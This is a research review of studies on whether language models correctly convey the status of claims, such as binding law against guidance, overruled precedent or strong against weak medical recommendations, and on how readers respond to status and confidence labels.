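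Some of the published counts don't add up. The number of answers that passed on wording is given as 44, but the counts sum to 43 when split by strength of recommendation and 45 when split by level of evidence. Correcting one answer would raise the pass rate for weak recommendations to 40% at most, so the gap between weak and strong recommendations would remain. The small number of weak recommendations is a bigger problem. Only 5 out of 15 passed, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 58%. The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.2 overstated weak recommendations, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often.

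### Right answers with the wrong legal authority

In law, an answer can be correct while the authority it names is wrong. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, measured this with 238 multiple-choice questions from Taiwan's 2022 and 2025 bar examinations. Each question had a verified answer and a verified governing provision, the article of the code that most directly decides it. Liao asked four models to answer every question five times, reasoning step by step. The models were not asked for citations but usually gave some. Software then checked whether each answer was right and whether the articles it cited included the governing provision.

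These are the percentages for criminal law:

| Model | Right answer, provision cited | Right answer, provision missed | Wrong answer, provision cited | Wrong answer, provision missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.6 | 42.4 | 15.2 | 20.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.5 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.5 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 44.8 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 10.2 |

Gemma answered 64% of the questions correctly, but two thirds of those answers missed the governing provision. An ordinary benchmark would add the first two columns and report only the 64%. The models did worse in civil law, where between 45% and 95% of their correct answers missed the provision. The third column shows the reverse problem, in which a model cites the right article but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

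In some of the misses, the model cited nothing. More often it cited other articles, which is worse for a reader because citing the code makes the answer appear to rest on binding law. In one civil question, governed by Article 1146 of the Civil Code, Gemma chose the correct option all five times but never cited that article. It cited other provisions 15 times, and most pairs of attempts had no article in common. A user who asked twice would probably have seen two different legal justifications for the same answer.

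The figures may exaggerate the problem in everyday use. Software counted an article as a miss even if a lawyer might have thought it relevant, and multiple-choice questions let a model reach the right answer by eliminating the others. Liao chose the models to represent common types, not the most advanced systems, so newer systems may do better, and Qwen's results suggest that improvement is possible.

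### Repealed, amended and overruled law

To avoid presenting outdated law as binding, a model has to understand how one legal text affects another.

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested this with LEGAL-LINK-EU, a set of 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union acts. The questions cover seven relations, such as one act repealing another, extending its validity or making it obsolete. The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and six models that anyone can download, ranging from Qwen3 4B to GPT-OSS 120B, under three conditions:

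- From memory, the models answered between 44% and 71% of the questions correctly.
- With the two acts in front of them, they scored between 68% and 97.5%.
- With altered versions of the acts, they scored between 13% and 32%.

The alterations changed details such as effective dates, scope and the relation between the acts, but did not state a wrong answer outright. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the altered text led most of the models to wrong answers. On questions about implied repeal, where a new act displaces an old one without naming it, Gemini's score fell from 98.8% with the true text to 4.7% with the altered text.

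The second result is encouraging for assistants that use retrieval. The third is harder to interpret because, although the prompt let the models disregard text that seemed misleading, a human reader with only a doctored statute might also believe it. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that the weakness is worst in law, yet four of their seven models scored even lower on medical questions with altered text. The test shows that models rely on official-looking documents, perhaps in any field. AI also wrote the questions and helped check their quality, and the multiple-choice format doesn't show how a model would word a claim's status in its own answer.

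Missing a repeal seems to hurt a model's answers more than missing an amendment. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai law, builds its questions from dated court decisions and scores the answers against the law now in force. Missing a repeal lowered a model's score by 0.79 points on the benchmark's grading scale, about three times the 0.25-point drop for amended law. Searching the law in force recovered 0.47 of those points for repealed law and 0.11 for amended law.

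Overruled cases pose a similar problem. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later one explicitly overruled the earlier. They gave five models the full text of each later opinion and asked which case it had overruled, so the models didn't have to remember or look up anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. GPT-5 was right on 82% of decisions since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882, a group of just 17.

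The researchers also named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier, allowing the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". The correct answer was always "true":

| Model | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 178 | 55 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 5 | 131 |

GPT-5 was more accurate than Gemini, at 75% against 42%. But it wrongly told the user 55 times that the court had not overruled a case, while Gemini did so only five times. Gemini mostly said that it didn't know. If one wrong "false" does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as one "unknown", Gemini has the better record. A lawyer about to cite the earlier case would surely put the ratio higher than that, because a wrong "false" gives her no reason to check the case, as an "unknown" would.

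Because "true" was always correct, a model that agreed with everything would have scored 100% on this question. As a check, the researchers reversed the cases and asked whether the earlier one had overruled the later, which is impossible. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected this every time, though they could have done so from the dates alone. The other three models confirmed that the later case had overruled the earlier one in fewer than 12% of pairs.

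*CaseFacts* (2026), a benchmark for checking legal claims, puts claims from overruled cases in a separate category. This lets researchers distinguish claims that were never true from claims that used to be law, which they couldn't do with a true-or-false score alone.

### "Must", "should" and "shall"

*The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) counted deontic modals, the words that express obligation, advice or permission, in several collections of human and AI writing. Overall, the AI text used fewer. In a collection of personal-advice questions and moral dilemmas, people used words such as "must", "should" and "have to" about 50 times per 10,000 words, while eleven models, including GPT-5, used them between 13 and 34 times.

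The shortage was uneven. These rates, per 10,000 words, are averages for a collection of news-based narratives and one of questions and answers, with AI text from GPT-4o and earlier versions of ChatGPT:

| Word | Human text | AI text |
|---|---|---|
| have to | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| should | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| need to | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| must | 2.5 | 3.4 |

For every 100 uses of "should", the people wrote "must" about 41 times and the models about 74 times. We would expect this if models turned advice into requirements, but the counts can't prove that they did. The AI text may have reported more real requirements, and the software could not distinguish a "must" that states a duty from one that marks an inference. The pattern also depends on the kind of writing, since GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both used "must" less than people did in short stories. Somebody would have to check each "must" against its source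 to find overstated status.

An assistant also has to read these words correctly in the documents it retrieves. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025) added words such as "must" or "should" to everyday sentences that describe no real duty, then asked models whether each sentence was deontic. GPT-4o said yes to 2% of the sentences without those words and 98% with them. The words also swayed people, but less. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), people's average rating rose from 1.9 to 3.3, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9.

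GPT-4o made the opposite error with sentences that did describe duties, recognising only 6% of them when they lacked a word like "must". One example in the study is a father who updates his children's emergency contact details at school. A model that relies on such keywords would miss any rule worded as a description and treat every "must" in an agency's guidance as law.

The wording of the question probably explains part of this result. A linguist might call any sentence deontic if its "must" expresses a duty, whether or not the duty is real. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o and two other models answered no for nearly all the everyday sentences, with or without the keyword. Other models' answers still depended on the keyword. Adding four worked examples and a request for reasoning cut the share of everyday sentences that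 the models labeled deontic from 88% to 28% on average. All of these models are now old, but a researcher who uses a model to judge expressed status should still ask it a precise question and check its labels against human ones.

The most recent models in any of these studies were tested on Chinese national standards, which, like ISO standards, use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted 7,306 errors in 488 standards and asked 14 models to review each document for errors. One of the five error categories concerned the strength of the wording, including "should" in place of "shall" and the reverse.

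GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did best, each finding about 42% of these errors. They found 65% to 76% of errors in document structure, and 71% to 82% of cases where the content didn't fit the standard's stated scope. Human reviewers found 83% of all the planted errors, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the best single model, found 52%. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's overall figure from 51% to 73% by dividing the review among several specialised agents.

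Under the strict scoring, a model got credit only if it named the right section, category and exact type of error, and some types overlap. For instance, a safety requirement worded with "should" could count either as "should" in place of "shall" or as wording that doesn't suit the content. The models were reviewing other people's text, so the test doesn't show how often they make such errors in their own. But a model that misses more than half of them in a document it was told to check is unlikely to catch them reliably in its own answers. The published results combine the types of wording error, so they don't show whether models miss weakened requirements more often than inflated recommendations.

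### Not knowing a status and misstating it

An assistant that presents guidance as law may have failed to recognize the text as guidance, or it may have recognized it and left that out of the answer. The wording is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. In the first case, the assistant needs a better source or instructions that allow it to express uncertainty. In the second, instructions or training on how to phrase the claim may be enough.

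To separate the two, a researcher can ask the model about a claim's status in a fresh conversation and compare the reply with the wording of its original answer. Liao did something similar with the Taiwanese civil-law questions. In one test, the models had to name up to three provisions that governed a case. Gemma, Llama and GPT-4o-mini found the right one for 5% to 7% of the questions, and Qwen for 42%. In another test, the models had to recite the text of an article or admit that they weren't sure of it. GPT-4o-mini admitted uncertainty about every article, yet it had cited articles in 90% of its ordinary answers. Gemma admitted uncertainty 9% of the time.

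These models mostly could not identify the authority, and GPT-4o-mini could indicate this when asked. Liao then added one sentence to the original prompt, allowing the models to reason without an article number if they were unsure of it. The share of answers with an article number fell from between 71% and 90% to about 5% for Gemma, Llama and GPT-4o-mini, and from 96% to 57% for Qwen. Accuracy hardly changed. Many of the citations were therefore unnecessary. Of the answers from the first three models that no longer gave a number, 86% still appealed to the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code". These general references claim less and are more likely to be true than an article number, but they give the reader less to check.

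The endoscopy study points to the other kind of failure. GPT-5.2 worded most weak recommendations correctly once the prompt mentioned strength, so it probably had the information, or could find it, but left it out of its ordinary answers. Asking directly for each recommendation's grade would have tested this better. Even that might underestimate what a model has learned, since *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) found information about evidence quality inside models that was missing from their stated grades.

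A model can also state the correct status and then ignore it. *Thomson* (2026) describes a test for this with 401 scenarios about overruled cases. In one version the user asks for legal advice, and in the other the user puts more pressure on the model to comply by telling it to summarise the case and draft a paragraph for a court filing. An AI judge checks separately whether the model's reasoning identifies the case as overruled and whether the model then declines to write the argument or explains why the case can't support it. A model that notes the overruling in its reasoning but drafts the paragraph anyway passes the first check and fails the second, and the user receives a confident argument based on an overruled case.

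## Do readers notice and use marks of status?

Stating each claim's status correctly is useful only if readers understand the wording and act on it. Psychologists and medical researchers have tested how people react when a message makes something sound required or optional. Experiments on AI answers have mostly tested marks of confidence, sources or authorship, and readers can learn little from these marks about what is binding.

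### "People should" and "most people think"

Kuang and Bicchieri (2024), in *Language matters*, gave 1,450 people in the United States ten tokens each and asked how many they would donate to a charity. Most participants first read a message encouraging them to donate all ten, and its wording varied:

| Message | Share who gave all ten tokens |
|---|---|
| "Donate all 10 tokens" | 35% |
| "People should donate" them | 29% |
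| Donating them is "desirable" | 22% |
| "Most people think one should donate" them | 12% |
| No message (calculated from the published odds ratios) | about 5% |

Participants then explained what the message had meant to them. Of those who read that donating everything was "permissible", 83% wrote that the choice was theirs, while 61% of those who read the bare instruction took it as a rule or as part of the task. Ordinary readers do notice the difference between permission and obligation. Messages about what most people think drew more complaints of vagueness than direct ones (20% against 7%), because readers wanted to know who these people were and how many. An assistant that reports common practice without those details will probably draw the same complaints.

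In a second game, 1,453 people read messages about returning half of the tokens that another player had trusted them with. The wording made almost no difference. Kuang and Bicchieri suggest that people already felt a strong duty to repay trust. If so, wording matters most to readers with no firm view of their duty, such as someone who asks an assistant whether she has a duty at all.

Both games tested the effect of how forceful a message sounded, with no law or official authority behind it. The phrase "most people think one should" reports opinions, not behaviour, so responses to it don't show how people read a statement of common practice. When Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) told people that a behaviour was common, people rated it as more required and more moral than before. The shift was larger for conventions and matters of fairness than for personal preferences or harmful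 acts.

Vests on service dogs are a convention, and no rule requires them. If an assistant says only "Many service dogs wear vests," a restaurant owner may think that a dog ought to have one.

### Strong and weak medical recommendations

Doctors have worked for years with the GRADE system, which labels recommendations as strong or weak (or "conditional"). In an allergy guideline, *Diagnosis and Rationale for Action against Cow's Milk Allergy (DRACMA) Guideline update*, a strong recommendation is meant to be one that most fully informed patients would want to follow. A conditional one is meant to be right for the majority, but many patients would decline it, so the doctor has to help each one decide.

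Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-informed language*, asked 1,081 doctors and 539 medical students in German-speaking countries what they would do with each kind:

| Recommendation | Treat all eligible patients | Treat selected patients | Only consider treatment | Average treated out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 87.3% | 4.9% | 7.8% | 88 (standard deviation 14) |
| Weak | 8.6% | 47.2% | 44.1% | 46 (standard deviation 25) |

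These readers plainly noticed the mark, since a weak recommendation halved the number of patients they would treat. They agreed about what "strong" meant but not about "weak", and a quarter of them felt unable to put a number on a weak recommendation. The survey described no particular patient or drug, so much of the spread in their answers must come from the doctors' own readings of the word, rather than from the differences between patients that GRADE expects doctors to consider. The average of 46 is also below the majority that the definition implies. The respondents were volunteers reporting what they would do, so their treatment of real patients may differ.

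Interviews with clinicians who treat children with cancer help to explain the low figure. In *Clinical practice guideline recommendation summaries for pediatric oncology health care professionals*, some took "weak" to mean "a failure" or "no better than a random recommendation". The researchers added a sentence explaining the term, but it didn't help. They also tried a filled circle for strong and a faded one for weak, but most clinicians mistook the circles for bullet points or found them confusing or unnecessary. *Using GRADE methodology for the development of public health guidelines* (2012) reports that guideline panels feared policymakers would use "weak" as an excuse to do nothing, which is one reason many panels now write "conditional".

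Readers can also easily misread "nonbinding" as "safe to ignore". If specialists misread a label from their own field, a restaurant owner will probably do no better with a tag such as "official interpretation".

Everyday words may work better than technical ones. Griebenow and colleagues also asked people to rank three statements about a drug. Some 87% saw that "could improve life expectancy" was weaker than "causes improved life expectancy". Only 49% saw the same about "is associated with", which some medical editors use to signal weaker evidence.

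### How sure the model sounds

Most reader experiments on AI answers concern confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers from three models, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, but people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about reliability that the explanations mostly didn't convey.

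The researchers then had the models open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers adjusted their ratings accordingly. In cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, mostly because they lacked the knowledge to find a better answer. Across these experiments they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. A warning helps little if the reader has no other information. A mark of status might help more, because a reader who sees "this is Justice Department guidance" knows where to look, but this experiment didn't test that.

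Longer explanations also raised people's confidence without improving their judgment. The restaurant answer that showed the status of each claim was more than twice as long as the plain one, so readers might trust it more just because of its length.

A preregistered experiment in 2023 tested whether people respond differently to first-person and impersonal expressions of uncertainty. 404 people, most of them with help from an AI search tool that was right half the time, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. When some of the tool's answers began with first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", people agreed with the tool less often (75% against 81%) and got more questions right (73% against 64%). Impersonal phrases such as "It's unclear, but it seems like" had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. The first-person phrases also made people less willing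 to use the tool, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid them.

An assistant can naturally state its own inference in the first person without sounding doubtful. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's". The neutral "I would answer it's" got 68%, the same as "I'm fairly sure it's", so readers apparently hear some doubt even in a phrase that only shows whose judgment it is. Small differences between phrases mean little, because the published rates move in steps of four percentage points, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase.

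Such phrases may also convey a different degree of confidence when translated. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked seven to ten native speakers of each of seven languages to judge how sure an AI sounded. Compared with English speakers, Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in the most doubtful phrases, and Japanese speakers heard less in the most confident ones.

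The largest of these experiments, by Warren and colleagues, found the smallest effects. They showed 5,151 American users of AI a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine, with a confidence mark, source icons, both or neither. Marking confidence as "high" instead of "low" raised the answer's perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, about as much as the answer being correct did. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of mark no longer affected their trust. They saw one static picture and had no decision to make, so the experiment may underestimate the effect of marks when something is at stake.

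### Legal advice with and without a lawyer

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, collected 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law in the UK and had both ChatGPT and lawyers answer them. Members of the public then rated, from 1 to 9, whether they would feel confident acting on each answer:

| Group | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Author hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
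| Author shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Author hidden, repeat experiment (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the author was hidden, people preferred ChatGPT's advice both times, by a moderate 0.55 standard deviations at first and by 0.37 in the repeat. The difference was too small to rule out chance when the author was shown. A further 110 people could tell the two kinds of text apart more often than chance would allow, so an inability to see any difference doesn't explain the preference.

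The experiments tested authorship, not status, and didn't relate people's ratings to whether the advice was right. But one pair of answers illustrates the difficulty readers faced. A homeowner asked about a council that had rejected a metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT cited several statutory provisions and advised complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that limits on material or colour apply only in special cases, such as a conservation area. The lawyer's answer more clearly separates what the council wants from what the law requires, but it is harder to follow.

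A lawyer who doubts either answer can look up the provisions and check whether they are in force, but some lawyers don't. Schneiders and colleagues mention *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer relied on cases that an AI had invented. They didn't test lawyers as readers, and none of the other experiments here gave lawyers and laypeople the same marked answers.

The nearest evidence about experts comes from *PaperTrail*, by Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in which 26 NASA researchers with access to the source papers used two tools to edit AI-written drafts about Mars exploration. One tool gave ordinary citations, and the other split each answer into claims and showed which had support in the papers, much as a warrant record would. The claim-by-claim tool lowered the researchers' trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, and they found it harder to use, but they kept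 about as much of the AI's text as before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that learning the tool in limited time left little energy for editing. A sample of 26 could easily miss a modest change in behaviour, and the marks concerned evidence, not binding force. Still, the result suggests that expertise alone won't make people use a mark.

A tenant or café owner acting alone has fewer resources, so a mark should include the next step for her, such as "this is the agency's view, so ask a lawyer before you rely on it in a dispute".

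### What labels do to the claims around them

When some items carry a warning, people tend to believe the unmarked ones more, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found signs of it in a survey about AI-generated images. When those images were labelled, participants more often believed misleading claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made pictures. They were also less willing to believe true claims illustrated with labelled images. Explaining the labels may not prevent the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier research in which it persisted after participants learned how the labelling worked.

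Nobody in these studies read labels about legal status, but the same thing could easily happen with them. If an assistant tags only its own inferences and the Justice Department's guidance, a statement of common practice such as "Service dogs wear vests" has no tag and may look like law. Tagging every claim would remove that ambiguity.

What a label says also affects how readers respond. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested an "AI-generated" label on a random sample of British adults. The label made an article seem less accurate but had few wider effects. According to the review in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels that warn of harm do more to discourage people from sharing misinformation than labels that only give an item's origin. By analogy, the label "departing from this could delay your approval" may influence a drug company more than the label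 "FDA guidance".

The experiments described here don't show whether people stop noticing a disclaimer they have seen many times, because none followed people through weeks of seeing the same notice. Designers often assume that people do stop noticing, which is plausible, but the literature review by Martin-Boyle and colleagues reports that simple, persistent disclaimers can be effective.

Marks can also slow readers down. In the medical-question experiment, people who saw the impersonal phrases spent about 23 seconds longer on a question when the answer was marked as uncertain.

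### An experiment on all four kinds of claim

None of these experiments recorded what people did when given AI answers that separated binding rules, official interpretations, common practice and the assistant's own inferences. Other experiments may have done so. Such an experiment would not be hard to run.

Participants would play the owner of a small business and ask an assistant about several problems. Each answer would contain one claim of each kind, and each participant would see one of five versions:

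- *Plain:* every claim in the same confident voice.
- *Padded:* the plain answer plus neutral background, to match the length of the marked versions.
- *Ordinary wording:* phrases such as "a regulation forbids" and "many owners do".
- *Full tags:* a status tag on every claim.
- *Partial tags:* tags on the official interpretation and the inference only.

The padded version would show whether readers respond to the marks or just to a longer answer. Tagging only some claims would test whether readers start to mistake an untagged common practice for law.

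After each answer, participants would decide whether to follow each claim, with a cash bonus at stake. Following a claim would cost a little. Breaking a binding rule would bring a large fine, ignoring the official interpretation would carry a smaller risk of one, and ignoring the common practice would be free. The assistant's inference would be wrong half the time, and participants could check it by asking for one more fact. They could also pay a small fee to open any source. Some answers would falsely tag guidance as a binding rule, to see which participants check.

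The main measure would be the gap between how many people follow the binding rule and how many follow the common practice. Here are some invented results:

| Result | Follow the binding rule | Follow the common practice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answer | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Marks help | 90% | 35% | 55 points |
| Marks only breed doubt | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

In the last row, as many people have stopped obeying the law as have stopped following a needless custom, so they haven't learned to tell the two apart.

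The study would need about 390 people per version, or just under 2,000 in all, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share who follow the common practice. A separate group of lawyers with access to a legal database could answer the same questions. If marks helped only the lawyers, assistants for the public would need a different design.

The result would count against marking if the gap were no wider in the marked versions than in the padded one, and the sample were large enough to rule out a useful improvement. It would also do so if more people broke binding rules, or if the false tags harmed participants more than the true ones helped them.

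## Building and training models to phrase claims by status

Marking the status of claims can help readers only if assistants do it reliably. How developers should achieve this depends partly on whether models already represent a claim's status internally but leave it out of their answers.

### What a model holds and what it states

A language model turns each sentence it reads into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple statistical program, to predict some property of the sentence from those numbers. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* describes probes trained on 22 publicly downloadable models to predict the strength of the evidence behind medical claims (high, moderate, low or very low). Strength of evidence differs from authority status, but both concern what a claim rests on rather than whether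 it is true.

The study scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen claim with a particular grade than to a randomly chosen claim without it. Guessing scores 50% and perfect sorting scores 100%. For example, if a probe for high-grade evidence gives two high-grade claims scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three other claims 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a high-grade claim with another claim. The probe scores the high-grade claim higher in five of them, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. The study averaged the AUROCs for the four grades.

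The median model scored 71.8%, so its activations held some information about evidence strength. But when asked to state the grade, the median model graded only 22.2% of the claims correctly, slightly worse than picking at random among the four grades (25%). Showing the models eight graded examples didn't help. The 22.2% excludes six of the 22 models, which gave no usable grades without examples.

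The comparison gave the probes an advantage, so this result may not reflect hidden knowledge that training could release. About 96% of the graded claims came from a database of clinical trials, and their grades depended on how each trial's automatic rigour score ranked against the others in the database. A model couldn't infer that ranking from one sentence about a trial's result, whereas each probe had learned the scale from more than 14,000 graded examples. The probes' accuracy was also modest. The median probe chose the right grade 47% of the time, slightly less than the 48.5% that answering "low" for every test claim would have scored.

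The probes had mostly detected vocabulary. A program that only counted words and letter sequences reached an AUROC of 78.9%, and adding the activations lowered its score. Probes trained on two grading systems and tested on a third scored 52.0%, about the same as guessing. On clinical topics they hadn't seen, the median was 58.0%. Larger models did no better than small ones, and the smallest scored highest. Pushing a model's activations towards "strong evidence" had no more effect on how certain it sounded than pushing them in a random direction.

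A developer therefore can't assume that a model has a general sense of a claim's standing and only needs to learn to express it. A model trained on these grades could do well by learning which words go with which grade, and then fail in another field. In law, for example, it might learn that "shall" means a rule and "FAQ" means guidance, and then misread the mandatory language common in federal guidance. Light training might still narrow the gap between probes and stated grades, as the study acknowledges, but the study didn't test this because it left the models unchanged.

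### Supplying status with the documents

A legal text's status usually depends on facts outside its wording, such as who issued it and when. Software can store those facts and pass them to the model with the text.

*LawCompass* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for Chinese law that searches 220,000 statutory provisions and 100,000 court cases. Before the model writes, software sorts the statutes by their rank in the legal hierarchy and the cases by their weight as references. The model also receives a catalogue with details such as each source's rank, article or case number, and court, along with instructions to cite only from that catalogue and to present higher authorities first. Citations appear as tags such as "statute 1" or "web 1", so a user can at least tell a law from a web page, and clicking on a tag can show whether a provision is still in force.

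In the evaluation, two annotators with legal backgrounds judged the relevance of the top five passages for 20 questions. Users with legal backgrounds rated the trustworthiness of the system's evidence 3.8 out of 5, and other users rated it 4.5. The evaluation didn't cover whether the answers stated each source's status correctly.

Another Chinese system uses court rank to choose which past cases to show the model. Pang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Legal-R1*, give each candidate case a base score:

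score = α × relevance + (1 − α) × authority

The authority value depends on the level of the court. In an invented example where α, the weight on relevance, is 0.7 and authority gets the remaining 0.3, a local court's case with a relevance of 0.9 and an authority of 0.3 scores 0.72. A high court's case with a relevance of 0.8 and an authority of 1.0 scores 0.86 and goes first. The system then deducts points from a case if the sentence the court imposed resembles those in the cases already chosen, so that the model receives cases with a range of outcomes.

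A weighted sum also lets authority make up for irrelevance. If α were 0.5, a high court's case with a relevance of 0.5 would score 0.75, above the local case's 0.60. Court rank also doesn't establish binding force, since ordinary judgments in China don't formally bind other courts. The authority value alone is therefore not enough for a model to show users whether a case is binding.

The full reranking step made little difference to Legal-R1's results. It raised the trained system's average on two Chinese legal benchmarks from 59.6 to 60.3, but lowered an untrained model's from 55.9 to 54.7. The training couldn't have taught the system to phrase claims by status, because Pang and colleagues trained only the part that decides what to search for. A separate, untrained model wrote the answers. Their reward covered answer accuracy, search quality, support from the evidence, and format, but not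 the status of claims.

*Evaluating RAG for French immigration law* (Abtout, Delaunay and Rakoczy, 2026) tested a system that tells employers which residence permit a foreign recruit needs. The software removed repealed articles from the French codes before any search. The prompt ranked agreements with other countries first, then the immigration code, the labour code and the government's public information site. If no authoritative citation supported a recommendation, the model had to answer "legal uncertainty".

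Retrieval raised the share of correct permit types from 50% to 75% for the larger of two models in a test on 52 invented applicants. Every version used the same prompt, so the test measured the effect of retrieval but not of ranking the sources. The required format also hid some of the information from the ranking. It separated the model's reasons from its legal citations, so an employer couldn't tell whether a particular requirement came from the code or from the information site.

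All these systems assume that somebody has recorded each document's status correctly, which *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) shows can be difficult. Gartner collected 8,311 documents on US health insurance and tagged 1,434 of them as authoritative, a decision he calls ambiguous. The tag was meant for legally binding texts and agencies' legal guidance, so it would have covered both the service-dog regulation and the Justice Department's answers. It also covers insurance contracts, which bind only the parties to them. A separate "legal" category includes both current and former law, so a search limited to it could return a repealed statute. One tag can also cover a lot of text, since seven files of contracts, coverage rules and medical policies contain 196 million words.

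Such tags help narrow a search, so a caseworker helping a Medicaid patient in New York can exclude Ohio's rules with certainty. But an assistant that states a claim's status needs separate fields for the issuer, the type of document, whom it binds, where it applies and when it is in force. Each passage needs its own fields, because guidance often restates binding law. Software that splits a document for searching should copy the fields to every piece.

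### Training a model to label its own sentences

Metadata describes a source, but the model also has to show how its own sentence relates to that source. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to do this as it writes. After each factual sentence, it lists the source sentences it used and labels each link with one of three relations:

- *Quotation:* the sentence copies the source's wording, or nearly does.
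- *Compression:* the sentence condenses one or more source sentences.
- *Inference:* the sentence draws a conclusion that the source supports but doesn't state.

The inference label closely matches an assistant's own inference. None of the labels distinguishes a statute from an advertisement, so a quotation from a vest seller's website would get the same label as a quotation from the regulation.

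The model first learned, through supervised fine-tuning, to reproduce reference answers whose labels GPT-4o had proposed and three experts had checked. Then, in reinforcement learning, it wrote several answers to each question and software scored them. This training made answers that scored above the average for their question more likely and the others less likely.

The reward score had two parts, one for similarity and one for labels. For similarity, the software matched each sentence the model wrote to the closest sentence in the reference answer and measured how much their wording overlapped. It gave zero to any sentence with no close match, then averaged the scores over the model's sentences. For labels, it matched each reference sentence to the closest one the model wrote and compared their labels using the F1 score. A label counted only if the document, the source sentence and the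 relation were all correct.

Suppose the reference sentence "The café can't charge this customer the $10" is based on two source sentences, both labelled as inference. If the model finds both but labels one as a quotation, only one label matches and its F1 is 50%. If it labels both as quotations, its F1 is 0, even though it found the right evidence.

The trained model's labels reached an F1 of 51.2. The best of 14 other models, GLM-4.5, reached 44.6, and GPT-5 only 17.9. Those models had a prompt with one worked example, so some of the gap probably comes from the trained model's practice with this dataset's conventions. Wei and colleagues also tested versions without parts of the training:

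| Version | F1 for labels | Word overlap with the reference (BLEU) | AI judge's score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5 | 35.6 | 2.25 |
| Fine-tuning only | 50.5 | 41.8 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning, then both rewards | 51.2 | 42.2 | 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning, then the label reward only | 60.3 | 24.6 | 2.71 |
| Fine-tuning, then the similarity reward only | 24.7 | 11.9 | 2.20 |

Fine-tuning raised the labels' F1 score by 18 points, while reinforcement learning with both rewards added less than one. Reinforcement learning improved the AI judge's score more, which covered the quality of the answer as well as the labels. When trained with only the label reward, the model produced the best labels of any version but worse answers.

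The last row is the strangest, because rewarding similarity made the answers much less similar to the reference. This is likely because the similarity reward averages over the sentences the model writes, so the model could score well by writing only the few it was most likely to get right. The label reward averages over the reference's sentences, so leaving one out lowers the score.

Inference remained the weakest relation. The AI judge scored the trained model's labels at 4.43 out of 5 for quotation, 2.45 for compression and 1.40 for inference. This weakness is a problem for an assistant that answers legal questions, because a reader can easily mistake an unmarked inference for law.

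### Training for faithful uncertainty

Researchers have made more progress in training models to match their hedges to their confidence than in training them to phrase claims by status. Hedging is easier to train because the correct labels come from the model itself.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the model first answers each question ten times. Software measures the model's confidence in each answer by its consistency with the other nine. If four of the nine contradict an answer, the confidence is 5/9, or 0.56, which a fixed table translates as "likely". Another model rewrites the answer to include that word, and the original model then trains on the rewritten answers.

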